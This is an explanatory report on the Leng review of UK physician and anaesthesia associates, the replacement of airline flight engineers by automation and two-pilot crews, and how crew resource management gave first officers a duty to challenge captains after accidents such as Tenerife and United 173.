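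Residents were also unsure who was meant to supervise associates, and some ended up doing it informally. This must have been awkward, because residents move from post to post while associates stay on the ward and get to know the consultants well. A resident who has just arrived may be reluctant to challenge someone the consultant has trusted for years.

In Leng's survey, 90% of physician associates were very or extremely confident in the supervision associates received, compared with 33% of consultants, 32% of GPs and 7% of resident doctors. In general practice, 98% of associates thought it appropriate for them to diagnose illnesses, but only 29% of doctors agreed. The survey took place during a bitter dispute, and Leng suspected that the truth lay between the extremes. The gap still matters when an associate works alone and decides when to call a doctor, as some nurse practitioners do.

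Anaesthesia associates caused less alarm about safety. They worked at only a few hospitals, on defined tasks in operating theatres, and their departments audited the results. Among doctors supervising them, 62% were very or extremely confident in the arrangements, compared with 45% of those supervising physician associates. However, the audits were small and of low quality, and anaesthesia associates had a higher rate than resident anaesthetists of "never events", which are serious incidents that proper precautions should prevent.

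### What patients thought the title meant

Emily Chesterton, a 30-year-old actor, died in November 2022 of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Her parents' MP, Barbara Keeley, read the coroner's conclusion to the Commons, as Hansard records. Chesterton had gone to her GP surgery with calf pain and shortness of breath on 31 October and again on 7 November, and saw the same physician associate both times. The coroner concluded that she "should have been immediately referred to a hospital emergency unit" and would probably have survived if she had been referred on either occasion.

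The coroner's conclusion covers the missed referral and does not mention the associate's title. The evidence that Chesterton thought she was seeing a doctor comes from messages shown to the inquest. Keeley told the Commons that Chesterton wrote in them of seeing "the doctor". Nobody can know whether Chesterton would have acted differently if she had known the associate was not a doctor.

Relatives of other patients who died told Leng they would have sought further help if they had known no doctor was involved. Patients and their families are a safeguard because they can ask for a doctor, come back sooner or go straight to hospital. They have less reason to do so if they believe a doctor has already ruled out anything serious. A misleading title can therefore weaken this safeguard.

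In a later case, the coroner did criticise the title. Pamela Marking died in February 2024. She had returned to an emergency department with a strangulated hernia two days after her first visit. Her care on the first visit, and later while doctors were anaesthetising her, contributed to her death. The first concern in the coroner's report, published by Patient Safety Learning, is that the term "physician associate" is "misleading to the public". The coroner was also worried about inadequate supervision, or too much delegation of undiagnosed patients to associates, according to Pulse's *Coroner calls for action on misleading physician associate title*.

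Patients often took "associate" to mean someone senior. Chesterton's mother thought it sounded grander than "general practitioner". Leng heard that the confusion persisted even when associates said plainly that they were not doctors, so better introductions would probably not have been enough. A new title may not be enough either. Many associates wore scrubs and a stethoscope, and in one British study nearly four in ten patients did not know that anaesthetists are doctors.

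### What Leng could and could not establish

The health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng in November 2024 to find out whether the two roles were safe and effective. Her team assessed 608 records, including published studies and local audits, and used only 24 as core evidence, none of them a randomised trial.

Two published studies compared the safety of physician associates' consultations in general practice with that of GPs' consultations. One, from 2015, found that associates' consultation records were more likely to be appropriate, but the other, from 2016, found their consultations to be of lower quality. In hospitals, coroners' warnings about preventable deaths mentioned associates disproportionately often for their numbers, but associates' rate of never events was not significantly different from that of resident doctors.

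Many studies were too small to detect anything but a very large difference. One compared associates in emergency departments with doctors in their second year after medical school and found no difference in how many patients came back within a week, but it could have detected only a difference of 50% or more. Studies also rarely adjusted for associates seeing patients who were easier to treat. Those in general practice did not follow patients over the long term, and none measured whether they made it easier for patients to be seen, although that was a main reason for employing associates.

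Leng also pointed out that doctors were supervising the associates when they performed about as well as newly qualified doctors on many measures, so the results do not show that an associate can safely replace a doctor. In American research on nurse practitioners, it is similarly hard to separate a clinician's own performance from the effect of supervision.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, submitted a dossier of nearly 600 comments, including reports of about 100 safety incidents that doctors had witnessed, most of which concerned misdiagnoses. Leng's team could not verify them and left them out of the formal evidence, but she considered them as context.

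She found no convincing reason to abolish either role, and no case for leaving them as they were.

### The recommendations

Leng published her report on 16 July 2025, with 18 recommendations. The first was to rename physician associates "physician assistants", because the old title confused patients and the new one described a supporting role. She also wanted standard badges, lanyards and clothing to distinguish them from doctors.

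The largest change to their scope concerned "undifferentiated" patients, those whom nobody has yet assessed or diagnosed. Leng recommended that physician assistants see these patients only under national clinical protocols, and she had in mind adults already triaged as having minor ailments. She drew the line there because almost all the safety concerns she had heard were about the first diagnosis and treatment. A clinician is most likely to miss a rare disease at that stage, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong care.

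She had some direct evidence for this. Newly qualified associates performed much like newly qualified doctors in several areas but were significantly weaker in diagnosis. The restriction therefore has more support than the weak studies of patient outcomes might suggest, though nobody has shown that it will reduce deaths.

New physician assistants should also spend at least two years in hospitals before moving to general practice or a mental health trust. Hospitals can supervise them more closely and notice problems sooner.

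Leng recommended that each assistant have a named doctor as line manager, accountable for the assistant's training, resources and performance, and that doctors receive management training and extra time for supervision. The extra time may matter more than naming a supervisor. A named supervisor gives a worried resident someone to go to, but a supervisor with a full clinic will still know most patients only from the assistant's notes.

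Many doctors had wanted a national scope of practice that set a ceiling on what associates could do. Leng rejected this, partly over concerns that it would be unworkable and unenforceable. Instead she proposed standard job descriptions for new assistants, who could take on more after further training and formal approval. They might eventually prescribe, and experienced assistants could apply for an "advanced" grade. The role could therefore widen again, but doctors' professional bodies would set the standards.

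### Challenges from both sides

Doctors' organisations thought this did not go far enough. The BMA called the review an "inadequate response" to a patient safety scandal (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'*). The BMA had already lost one case against the GMC in April 2025, over the decision to apply the same basic professional standards to doctors and associates (Tan, 2025).

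Chesterton's parents and the campaign group Anaesthetists United brought a second case, with the BMA's support. They argued that the GMC should limit what associates may do after qualifying. Doctors specialise step by step, so a supervisor has a fair idea of what a colleague at a given stage can manage. An associate might have worked anywhere, so the supervisor has to guess what they can do. The GMC told associates to work within their competence, but the claimants said that associates did not know enough to recognise its limits.

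Lambert dismissed the claim in September 2025. Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs* reports that she found the GMC had acted rationally, because hard limits could stop associates from doing work they were competent to do. She ruled on whether the GMC's approach was lawful, not on whether limits would be safer. Tom Dolphin, who chairs the BMA's council, said doctors were still right to want limits.

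The associates' side has challenged in court the decision to accept and carry out Leng's recommendations. Supporters of the case say that she found no evidence that associates were unsafe, and that the government published no impact assessment before it acted. They also object to the consultation and to the influence of interested groups. Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026) reports that the court first refused permission for the case without a hearing. It found that the review was an independent exercise of judgement and rejected the allegation that it was meant to appease anyone. Mr Justice Sheldon heard a renewed request for permission in September 2026 and reserved judgment.

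Associates have good reason to feel aggrieved. Patients were mostly satisfied with their care, and several senior doctors who worked with them spoke highly of them. Employers, not associates, had put them on doctors' rotas. But the studies were too weak to show whether associates were safe. The NHS had widened the role without good evidence, and Leng had to decide how much of the expansion to keep while that evidence was still lacking. Caution seems reasonable for undiagnosed patients. The case for a permanent limit on everything associates do is weaker, because it would also rule out tasks they can train for and show they can do competently.

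### The position in late 2026

The government accepted every recommendation on the day of publication. Londonwide LMCs' *Leng review of physician associates published* notes that NHS England then wrote to employers and associates. But the rule on undiagnosed patients depends on protocols that are still in draft.

Leng's draft, published in October 2026, would let physician assistants see patients whom nobody has assessed, provided they work in a consultant-led team and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. The BMA says they must not assess, diagnose or manage such patients at all, and called the document "doomed to repeat the same mistakes" (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). How much the doctor's involvement safeguards patients depends largely on whether the doctor examines them or works only from the assistant's notes, like a physician reviewing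 a nurse practitioner's charts.

The government has asked 84 organisations for their views but refuses to name them, saying that disclosure could discourage frank discussion. Pye (2026) reported on 4 December, in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*, that the BMA objects to the secrecy. From 13 December, under the 2024 order that created the GMC's register, only people on that register may call themselves physician or anaesthesia associates, although the government has agreed to drop both titles.

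### Jobs and services

Leng found that the controversy, together with limits the medical royal colleges had placed on associates' work, had already stopped the growth in both roles and led to some redundancies, though she did not say how many. The two-year rule will also keep new graduates out of general practice, where about half of physician associates work.

The effect on services is harder to measure. General practices tended to employ associates in areas where they had trouble recruiting, so those areas have the most to lose. On hospital wards, associates provided continuity as resident doctors came and went, and some ran routine services such as lumbar punctures. Leng wanted that work to continue under proper quality checks.

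The number of GP appointments may not change much, since a 2025 government analysis found no difference in that number between groups of practices with physician associates and groups without them. But practices that lose an associate will still have to find someone else to see the associate's patients.

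## Flight engineers and the crew seat that automation took over

A flight engineer was the third member of an airliner's cockpit crew, alongside the captain and copilot. The engineer looked after the engines and systems such as fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure while the pilots flew the aircraft. Large American airliners had to carry a flight engineer from the late 1940s, but by the 1980s manufacturers were designing new models without a seat for one.

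Unlike British physician associates, who lost part of their scope because of doubts about their diagnoses, flight engineers lost their jobs because machines took over much of their work and the two pilots took over the rest. Here the automation was promoted, since it could now run systems that a person used to operate.

### What the engineer watched

On a piston-engined airliner of the 1950s, the engineer monitored dials and gauges for signs that something had failed or was about to. Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958) describe the job at Eastern Air Lines in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board*. The engineer handled items such as the propellers, ignition, de-icing and cowl flaps, which control the flow of cooling air over an engine. An engineer who noticed a problem reported it to the captain and to the mechanics on the ground, who repaired it and certified the aircraft fit to fly.

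Pan American began carrying mechanics in the 1930s because some of its aircraft landed in places with few repair facilities. Domestic airlines needed them less. But after a series of accidents to large four-engined airliners in 1946 and 1947, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, campaigned for a third crew member to relieve the pilots. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, required a flight engineer on aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. It argued that flying these aircraft could at times overload two pilots, even with the aircraft's automatic devices.

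Most airlines and manufacturers had opposed the idea. According to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), the exceptions had an interest of their own, because Lockheed had designed its Constellation with an engineer's position and Eastern and TWA had committed to buying the plane.

### A mechanic or a third pilot

The 1948 rule required a flight engineer's certificate but left open who should hold it. Some airlines used mechanics and others used pilots. When Eastern ordered its first jets, the mechanics' and pilots' unions each tried to secure the job for their own members.

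The Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA), which represented Eastern's roughly 600 engineers, wanted every engineer to hold a mechanic's licence as well. ALPA wanted everyone in the cockpit of the new turbine-powered aircraft to be a pilot. Each union told Eastern that its members would not fly, or at least not fly the new aircraft, unless the airline met its demand. In January 1958 President Eisenhower created two emergency boards, one for each dispute, and appointed the same three men to both. Such boards investigate and make recommendations but cannot impose a settlement.

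The argument over qualifications was also about which union would survive. FEIA wanted all engineers to pay it dues, and it wanted Eastern to keep engineers even if the government dropped its rule. FEIA had reason to worry, because when United decided in 1955 to hire only engineers who were also qualified pilots, United's engineers went on strike and its pilots kept flying. Leaders of the AFL-CIO, the federation to which both unions belonged, urged them to merge. ALPA was willing to discuss it, but FEIA feared that the larger union would absorb it.

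ALPA also said that treating flight engineering as a separate craft would challenge the captain's command. Cole and colleagues largely accepted this. They reasoned that the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board and so should have a strong voice in what qualifications the crew needed, much as skilled tradesmen had in the qualifications of their helpers.

Cole and colleagues found that mechanics and pilots had equal safety records in the third seat of piston aircraft. They expected jets to be different, because some of the engineer's tasks would disappear with the piston engine, others would become automatic, and several controls would move to the pilots' panel. The pilots would also have to make faster decisions in heavier traffic, so they would need someone who could navigate, handle the radio and land the aircraft in an emergency. This was partly a forecast, because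 no American airline had yet flown jets in service, but the US Air Force was already flying large jets without a mechanic in the crew.

They recommended that engineers on Eastern's jets hold a commercial pilot's licence and be able to land the aircraft. Engineers without a licence could stay on piston and turboprop aircraft. Those who wanted pilot training would get it in their own time, at the company's expense and without losing seniority.

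Cole and colleagues also wanted a crew that worked "as nearly as possible as one man" and whose members thought alike. They had good reason, since the feud between the unions was itself a danger in the cockpit. But a mechanic may notice things that a pilot does not, and someone with a separate licence, union and career may find it easier to disagree with a captain. A crew with the same training loses some of these advantages.

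In 1961 the National Mediation Board, which handles airline labour disputes, ruled for the pilots at one airline. Engineers and pilots at other airlines then joined the dispute, and a presidential commission had to work out the two unions' rights. The pilots' view of the job became more widely accepted, and the third crew member that Frontier Airlines removed from its Boeing 737s in 1976 was a pilot.

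### The 1981 task force

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. This let manufacturers win approval for two-person crews on the DC-9 that year and on the 737 in 1967. Union agreements still kept a third person on some of these aircraft. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United flew its 737s with three-person crews until 1981.

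The dispute came to a head over the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with a more automated cockpit, which the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected strongly. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to judge whether two people could safely fly this aircraft and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767. The experts were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

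Much of the evidence came from interested parties. Boeing, which had aircraft to sell, claimed its study showed two-person crews were safer. ALPA and FEIA, by now on the same side, cited studies that favoured three-person crews, which would protect their members' jobs. McLucas and colleagues thought both sides sincerely cared about safety, but they did not rely on either side's figures. They analysed 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, 74 of which involved crew error or another crew-related factor.

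| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

McLucas and colleagues concluded that the accident figures did not show an advantage for either crew size. The first row favours two-person crews and contains the only statistically significant difference in the table, but most of that difference came from Boeing 747s, largely because of injuries in turbulence, which an engineer could hardly have prevented. The last row favours three-person crews, but their aircraft flew about twice as long per departure, which lowers their hourly accident rate because most accidents happen near airports.

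Some of the other evidence favoured the engineer. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. Among near-collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is at least a fair share for someone with a poor view, although a pilot might have seen the other aircraft a moment later. But three-person crews also reported more near-collisions per departure. McLucas and colleagues thought voluntary reports too unreliable to decide the question.

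The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, measured workload by timing pilots' tasks and comparing the times with those for an earlier DC-9. This method measures physical actions but not mental effort. Pilots from the company and the FAA also flew the aircraft on a simulated airline schedule, with long days, busy airports, staged equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. They all agreed that two people could manage.

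ALPA objected that averages hid the moments when pilots had too much to do, and that the test crews had made numerous errors even though their workload never became high. It wanted crews of two and three to fly the same difficult flights in a simulator. McLucas and colleagues rejected this because training, personality and cockpit design would probably obscure any effect of crew size. They may have been right, but as a result nobody ran the most direct comparison. Their own accident figures compared different aircraft, most of them designed for the crew size they carried.

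Pilots raised another objection that was harder to dismiss. Airlines are allowed to fly an aircraft with certain equipment broken, and this could include the automatic equipment that had justified removing the engineer. McLucas and colleagues thought the DC-9-80 tests had covered this problem well enough, but recommended that future tests examine combinations of failures.

They reported on 2 July 1981 that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third would not be justified on safety grounds. Two people might also be able to fly the new Boeings, subject to testing. ALPA had itself conceded that the third crew member might eventually become unnecessary.

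### Where the engineer's work went

Boeing had designed the 757 and 767 for two pilots, but because of union pressure it could not count on airlines accepting that. Eastern, the first customer for the 757, required three crew members on every new jet, with a full panel for the engineer. The first 767s were to have three-person cockpits, and Boeing planned to certify that version in July 1982 and the two-person version seven months later. After the task force reported, Boeing brought the two-person version forward and converted aircraft it had already begun to build with an engineer's station.

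By then, the engineer's work had been shrinking for more than twenty years. The switch to jets first eliminated the tasks that only piston engines needed, such as adjusting the cowl flaps and watching cylinder temperatures.

Automatic systems then took over much of the routine operation, including electrical power. The DC-8, one of the jets Eastern had ordered in the 1950s, had four generators. If one failed, a warning would come on and the other three would carry the load. The crew did not have to diagnose the fault in the air, since they could seldom repair it there.

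Automation next took over the engineer's job of scanning a wall of gauges for readings that looked wrong. On the 767, computers compare readings with set limits and display a message when one is outside them. Pilots must act at once on a red warning and soon on an amber caution, but they can leave an advisory until they have time. Some engine readings stay off the screen until they become abnormal. Supporters of three-person crews objected to this, saying that pilots would no longer have continuous information about some systems. Boeing replied that automation would monitor those systems more reliably than a third person could.

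The two pilots took over the flight engineer's tasks that had not been automated. Designers put the remaining controls within reach of both pilots, who now had to work through the checklist when an alert appeared and monitor the automation. Two airline pilots who flew the DC-9-80 told the task force that its new flight guidance system reduced their workload but still needed monitoring.

The engineer had also shielded the pilots from interruptions, for example by dealing with the cabin crew and the airline's maintenance staff. McLucas and colleagues wanted to remove these interruptions instead of finding someone else to handle them. They recommended training cabin crew to solve passengers' problems themselves and supported a ban on unnecessary conversation at critical stages of flight.

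### Alerts and doubts

Suppose the oil pressure in one engine drifts down for an hour but stays within limits. An engineer who has watched that engine all day might tell the captain that it doesn't look right, even without being able to name a fault. An alert with a fixed threshold appears only when the pressure reaches that threshold. The pilots can check the reading earlier, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so while no alert is showing.

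An engineer could also comment on things outside the engine panel, such as a wrong altitude or a captain's poor decision. An alert covers only problems its designer anticipated, so alerts for machine faults don't catch a pilot's mistake unless someone has written a rule for that too.

It is hard to say how often engineers provided this protection. McLucas and colleagues cite a study of 17 approach and landing accidents by federal investigators. The third crew member warned the pilot about a departure from the correct flight path on only two of the 12 aircraft with three-person crews. This suggests that engineers often missed the problem or kept quiet, and in some well-known accidents the captain did not act on an engineer's warning. But a study of accidents leaves out every flight on which a warning prevented one. The altitude reports may reflect some of those flights, but they are also weak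 evidence.

Alerts have advantages over a flight engineer, who could be afraid of the captain and, according to manufacturers, got bored when underused. The losses from replacing the engineer are mostly in unusual situations, where they are also hardest to count. Nothing in the accident record suggests that they were large enough to outweigh the gains.

The captain remained accountable for the flight after the engineer left. But manufacturers gained more influence over what the captain knew, because their engineers had chosen the thresholds and the ranking of messages months or years earlier. Some of the checking therefore had to happen before the aircraft entered service. McLucas and colleagues recommended that the FAA hire more experts in digital systems and set up procedures for certifying software and tracking changes to it.

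### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since proposed having fewer than two pilots at the controls. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that each can rest. Under *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly alone from departure to arrival.

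The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposed rest would last two hours or more.

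When something went wrong and the pilot on duty had to wake the other, crews in the simulator found it difficult to work as a team again. The woken pilot was groggy and had missed everything that happened during the sleep. Earlier research suggests that this grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment struggled to keep to the recovery period after waking, and several thought a fixed period was unrealistic. The pilot on duty also has to decide alone whether a problem is serious enough to wake a colleague, much as some nurse practitioners decide alone when to consult a doctor.

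These experiments have limits. At least one had few participants, and the crews in the sleep experiment had no specific procedure for briefing a colleague who had just woken up. Rutten and colleagues also could not estimate how well the systems meant to help with briefings would work, because manufacturers did not give them details.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. Its main concerns were undetected incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks and toilet breaks. It left open the possibility of smaller crews in the future. A "smart cockpit" might monitor the pilot's alertness and take over more work, but its value would first have to be shown on flights with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the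 agency had already indicated in January that cockpits would have to change first.

McLucas and colleagues also had inconclusive evidence but accepted the smaller crew. The difference is reasonable because jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in the United States by 1981, while airliners with one pilot at the controls have no comparable record. EASA's approach would let the automation build a record while a second pilot is still there to catch its failures.

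The decision has slowed the manufacturers. Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain at the research stage for some years. Work on cockpit automation still continues. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

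In a related US dispute over business jets, the FAA withdrew exemptions in September 2026 that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that a month later the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow such flights. The case shows that operators may ignore the conditions attached to a smaller crew, though it does not show that one pilot is unsafe in an airliner.

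On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by ALPA and the international pilots' federation to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes proposals for smaller crews as cost-cutting. The unions are defending their members' jobs, and manufacturers and airlines stand to gain from smaller crews. But ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, also argues that two pilots check each other's work and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. EASA raised both points independently. The checking works only if the copilot is willing to tell the captain about a mistake.

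## How cockpit crews gained a duty to challenge the captain

An airliner's captain has the final say over a flight. The copilot, or first officer, is second in command. The two usually take turns flying the aircraft, and while one flies, the other works the radio and checks the flying. In principle, first officers could always point out a mistake, but until about 1980 airlines did little to make sure they did. First officers now have a duty to point out mistakes. They are trained to do so, have set phrases to use, and may overrule the captain in a few situations.

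Accident investigators pressed for this change because they repeatedly found that someone in the crew had noticed the danger and mentioned it. The flight engineer, whose job automation later took over, spoke up in all three accidents described here.

### Three warnings that failed

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were preparing to leave Tenerife in drifting low cloud. The KLM captain began his take-off while the other aircraft, from Pan American, was still taxiing along the runway. The collision killed 583 people.

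The cockpit transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* shows that the KLM captain had accepted a correction a minute earlier. When his copilot told him they had no clearance from air traffic control, he told the copilot to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to fly after take-off but not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes while the copilot was still reading the route back, and this time the copilot did not object. Instead, the copilot told the tower they were "now at takeoff", which the controller understood to mean they were in position and waiting.

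About twenty seconds later, the flight engineer heard the Pan American crew promise to report when they had left the runway. He asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it and named Pan American. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Neither of the others objected again, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

The flight engineer at Tenerife was right to worry, but he raised his concern as a question, so the captain could dismiss it with a wrong answer. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists that answer as part of the accident's fundamental cause. It suggests that the captain's "great prestige" might have made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. He was also in a hurry, because new Dutch rules exposed captains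 to prosecution if they exceeded their permitted hours.

The crew of United Airlines flight 173 had far more time. On 28 December 1978 their DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing gear problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when it began to circle and burned about 220 pounds a minute, enough for roughly an hour. It ran out of fuel and crashed after an hour and three minutes. Ten of the 189 people on board died, including the flight engineer.

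The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, printed the crew's remarks in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). With about 5,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The first officer questioned the fifteen minutes, and the engineer said that it would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain still had the engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. At the rate they were burning fuel, another fifteen minutes would have left them about 1,700 pounds.

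The engineer later said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said "Okay" and went on to what they should do if the gear collapsed. When the first officer warned that they were about to lose an engine, the captain asked why. The first officer did not say outright that they should get the aircraft on the ground until after that engine had stopped.

The other two crew members had told the captain about the fuel, but neither had told him how many minutes it would last or that he had to land. Under the airline's manual, crew members already had to advise the captain at once if they noticed a departure from safe practice, so a written duty was evidently not enough. The NTSB recommended training captains in more participative management and the rest of the crew in assertiveness.

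Korean Air Cargo flight 8509 crashed 55 seconds after taking off from Stansted, near London, on 22 December 1999. The captain was flying the Boeing 747 in darkness and cloud. His attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, was faulty and showed them as level throughout the flight. The first officer's indicator was working, and an alarm sounded several times because the two instruments showed different readings.

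The captain turned left and kept turning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous Roll-attitude Indication Cited In Loss of Control of B-747 Freighter* (2004), the engineer said in Korean that the bank (the aircraft's sideways tilt) was "not working". He then called "bank, bank" and mentioned the standby indicator, a separate instrument that would have shown the tilt. The captain did not answer or level the wings. The aircraft hit the ground tilted almost 90 degrees to the left, killing all four people on board.

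The first officer said nothing about the tilt. He had 195 hours on the 747, compared with the captain's 8,495, and the captain had criticised him several times before take-off, once for failing to answer a radio call. Investigators thought these remarks had discouraged him from speaking up, but they couldn't tell whether he was afraid to speak or too busy to notice the tilt.

The British investigators recommended that Korean Air adapt its imported training to Korean culture. Culture may have played a part, but a Dutch crew and an American one had failed in similar ways twenty years earlier.

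### The 1994 study

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined how common such failures were. Of the 293 accidents that large American carriers had between 1978 and 1990, the NTSB had investigated 75 in depth and found the crew at least partly responsible in 37 of those. The review covered these 37, including Flight 173. NTSB staff listed every specific error they could identify from the investigation files, 302 in all.

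Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge, in which one crew member made a mistake and another did not catch it. They occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers accounted for 54 of the failures, flight engineers for six and captains for the remaining ten. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the uncaught mistake as a cause of the accident.

Captains made 49 of the 51 poor tactical decisions. Usually, a captain who was flying stuck to a plan that had stopped working. Sixteen times, in ten accidents, a captain continued an approach instead of making a *go-around*, which means climbing away to try again.

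Nobody challenged 28 of the 51 bad decisions, and most of those 28 were failures to act. These are harder to challenge than wrong actions because they give the first officer no obvious moment to speak. If the captain hasn't started the approach yet, the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that he will. Mentioning a forgotten switch is also easier than disputing a decision, which can sound like disputing the captain's authority.

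The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. The NTSB drew no firm conclusion from this. One possible reason is that flying takes up attention that a captain needs for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying. Another possible reason is that captains have little trouble correcting a first officer, so a first officer's mistakes while flying are less likely to end in an accident.

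Where the files gave the information, just over half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, and 11 of 15 accidents happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together.

Like any study of accidents, this one leaves out the flights on which a challenge prevented an accident. The records also rarely showed whether a silent crew member had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. The difference matters because assertiveness training doesn't help a pilot who missed the mistake while looking at a chart.

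### From a right to speak to a duty

*Crew resource management* (CRM) trains crews to use all the people and information available to them, including cabin crew and dispatchers on the ground. NASA held a workshop on CRM with the industry in 1979, and United started a programme two years later. The FAA's guidance, which the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) summarises, had three parts: classroom teaching, regular simulator practice with feedback from video recordings, and reinforcement by instructors and managers in everyday work. Crew members learn to ask questions, to argue for the course they think best, and to persist.

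The NTSB wanted this training to be compulsory, which it became later in the 1990s. It also wanted captains to practise receiving challenges. In an ordinary simulator session, a pilot who flies well gives a colleague nothing to challenge, so the NTSB suggested that the flying pilot should sometimes make a mistake on purpose.

Much of the training is about wording. The researcher Fischer ranked pilots' requests from commands down to hints and found that captains were more likely than first officers to name a specific action and to do so forcefully. When first officers talked about something they planned to do themselves, they sought the captain's agreement 57% of the time, while captains hardly ever asked permission.

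Many airlines now teach junior pilots a sequence of increasingly direct statements, so that they can begin politely and know what to say next if that fails. On flight 173, a first officer trained this way might have begun by asking how long 5,000 pounds of fuel would last. If that changed nothing, he would have said that the engines would stop in a little over twenty minutes, and then that they had to start the approach now.

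Under the *two-challenge rule*, the final step in escalation, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges assumes that the colleague is incapacitated and takes the controls. The rule works well when a captain has fallen ill without slumping over, and the first officer does not have to prove that the captain's judgment is wrong.

It is less clear that the rule would have saved the three flights. The KLM captain responded with complete confidence, and the captain of flight 173 also responded, so whether the rule would have applied to them depends on what counts as an adequate response. The rule is meant for silence like the Korean captain's, but the engineer was the one calling out, and he had no flight controls. The first officer, who had them, would have had to recognise the problem and take over within about 18 seconds of the start of the turn.

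Airlines also renamed the "pilot not flying" the *pilot monitoring*. The new title makes watching the flight a task in itself, so a pilot who neglects it has failed at the job. But changing a title doesn't guarantee that anyone watches. Sumwalt, an NTSB official, called poor monitoring "The Problem that Never Went Away" in the presentation *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*.

A first officer's right to challenge the captain is strongest during landing. At many airlines either pilot can call for a go-around, and the pilot flying must then climb away, whatever their ranks. They discuss the reasons afterwards. Airlines also set limits on factors such as speed and rate of descent that an approach must meet at a certain height, such as 500 feet. These limits let a first officer object by pointing out that the aircraft is too fast, instead of having to argue that the captain's judgment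 is poor.

Airlines can let the more cautious pilot decide here because an unnecessary go-around usually just uses some extra fuel and takes a few minutes. Abandoning a take-off at high speed is much riskier, and many airlines reserve that decision for the captain.

### Whether the training works

Attitudes are the easiest thing to measure, and after a first course, pilots are more inclined to agree that a first officer should question a captain. Research by NASA and the FAA, cited in the NTSB's 1994 recommendations, found that this improvement tends to disappear without refresher training. Agreeing on a questionnaire also takes much less nerve than interrupting a captain on a difficult approach.

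Behaviour in a simulator is better evidence, because an observer can see whether a first officer speaks up and whether the captain acts on it. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training in 2001 and found that it generally changed behaviour in the intended direction, but they couldn't establish an effect on safety. Crews in a simulator know that they are being watched and are not in danger. They also expect something to go wrong, and may never have to work with that captain again.

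Nobody has shown convincingly how much the training reduced accidents. According to the 1994 study, passenger deaths per million boardings on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88, before the FAA required the training. Some airlines had already adopted it voluntarily, but aircraft, warning systems and simulators were also improving.

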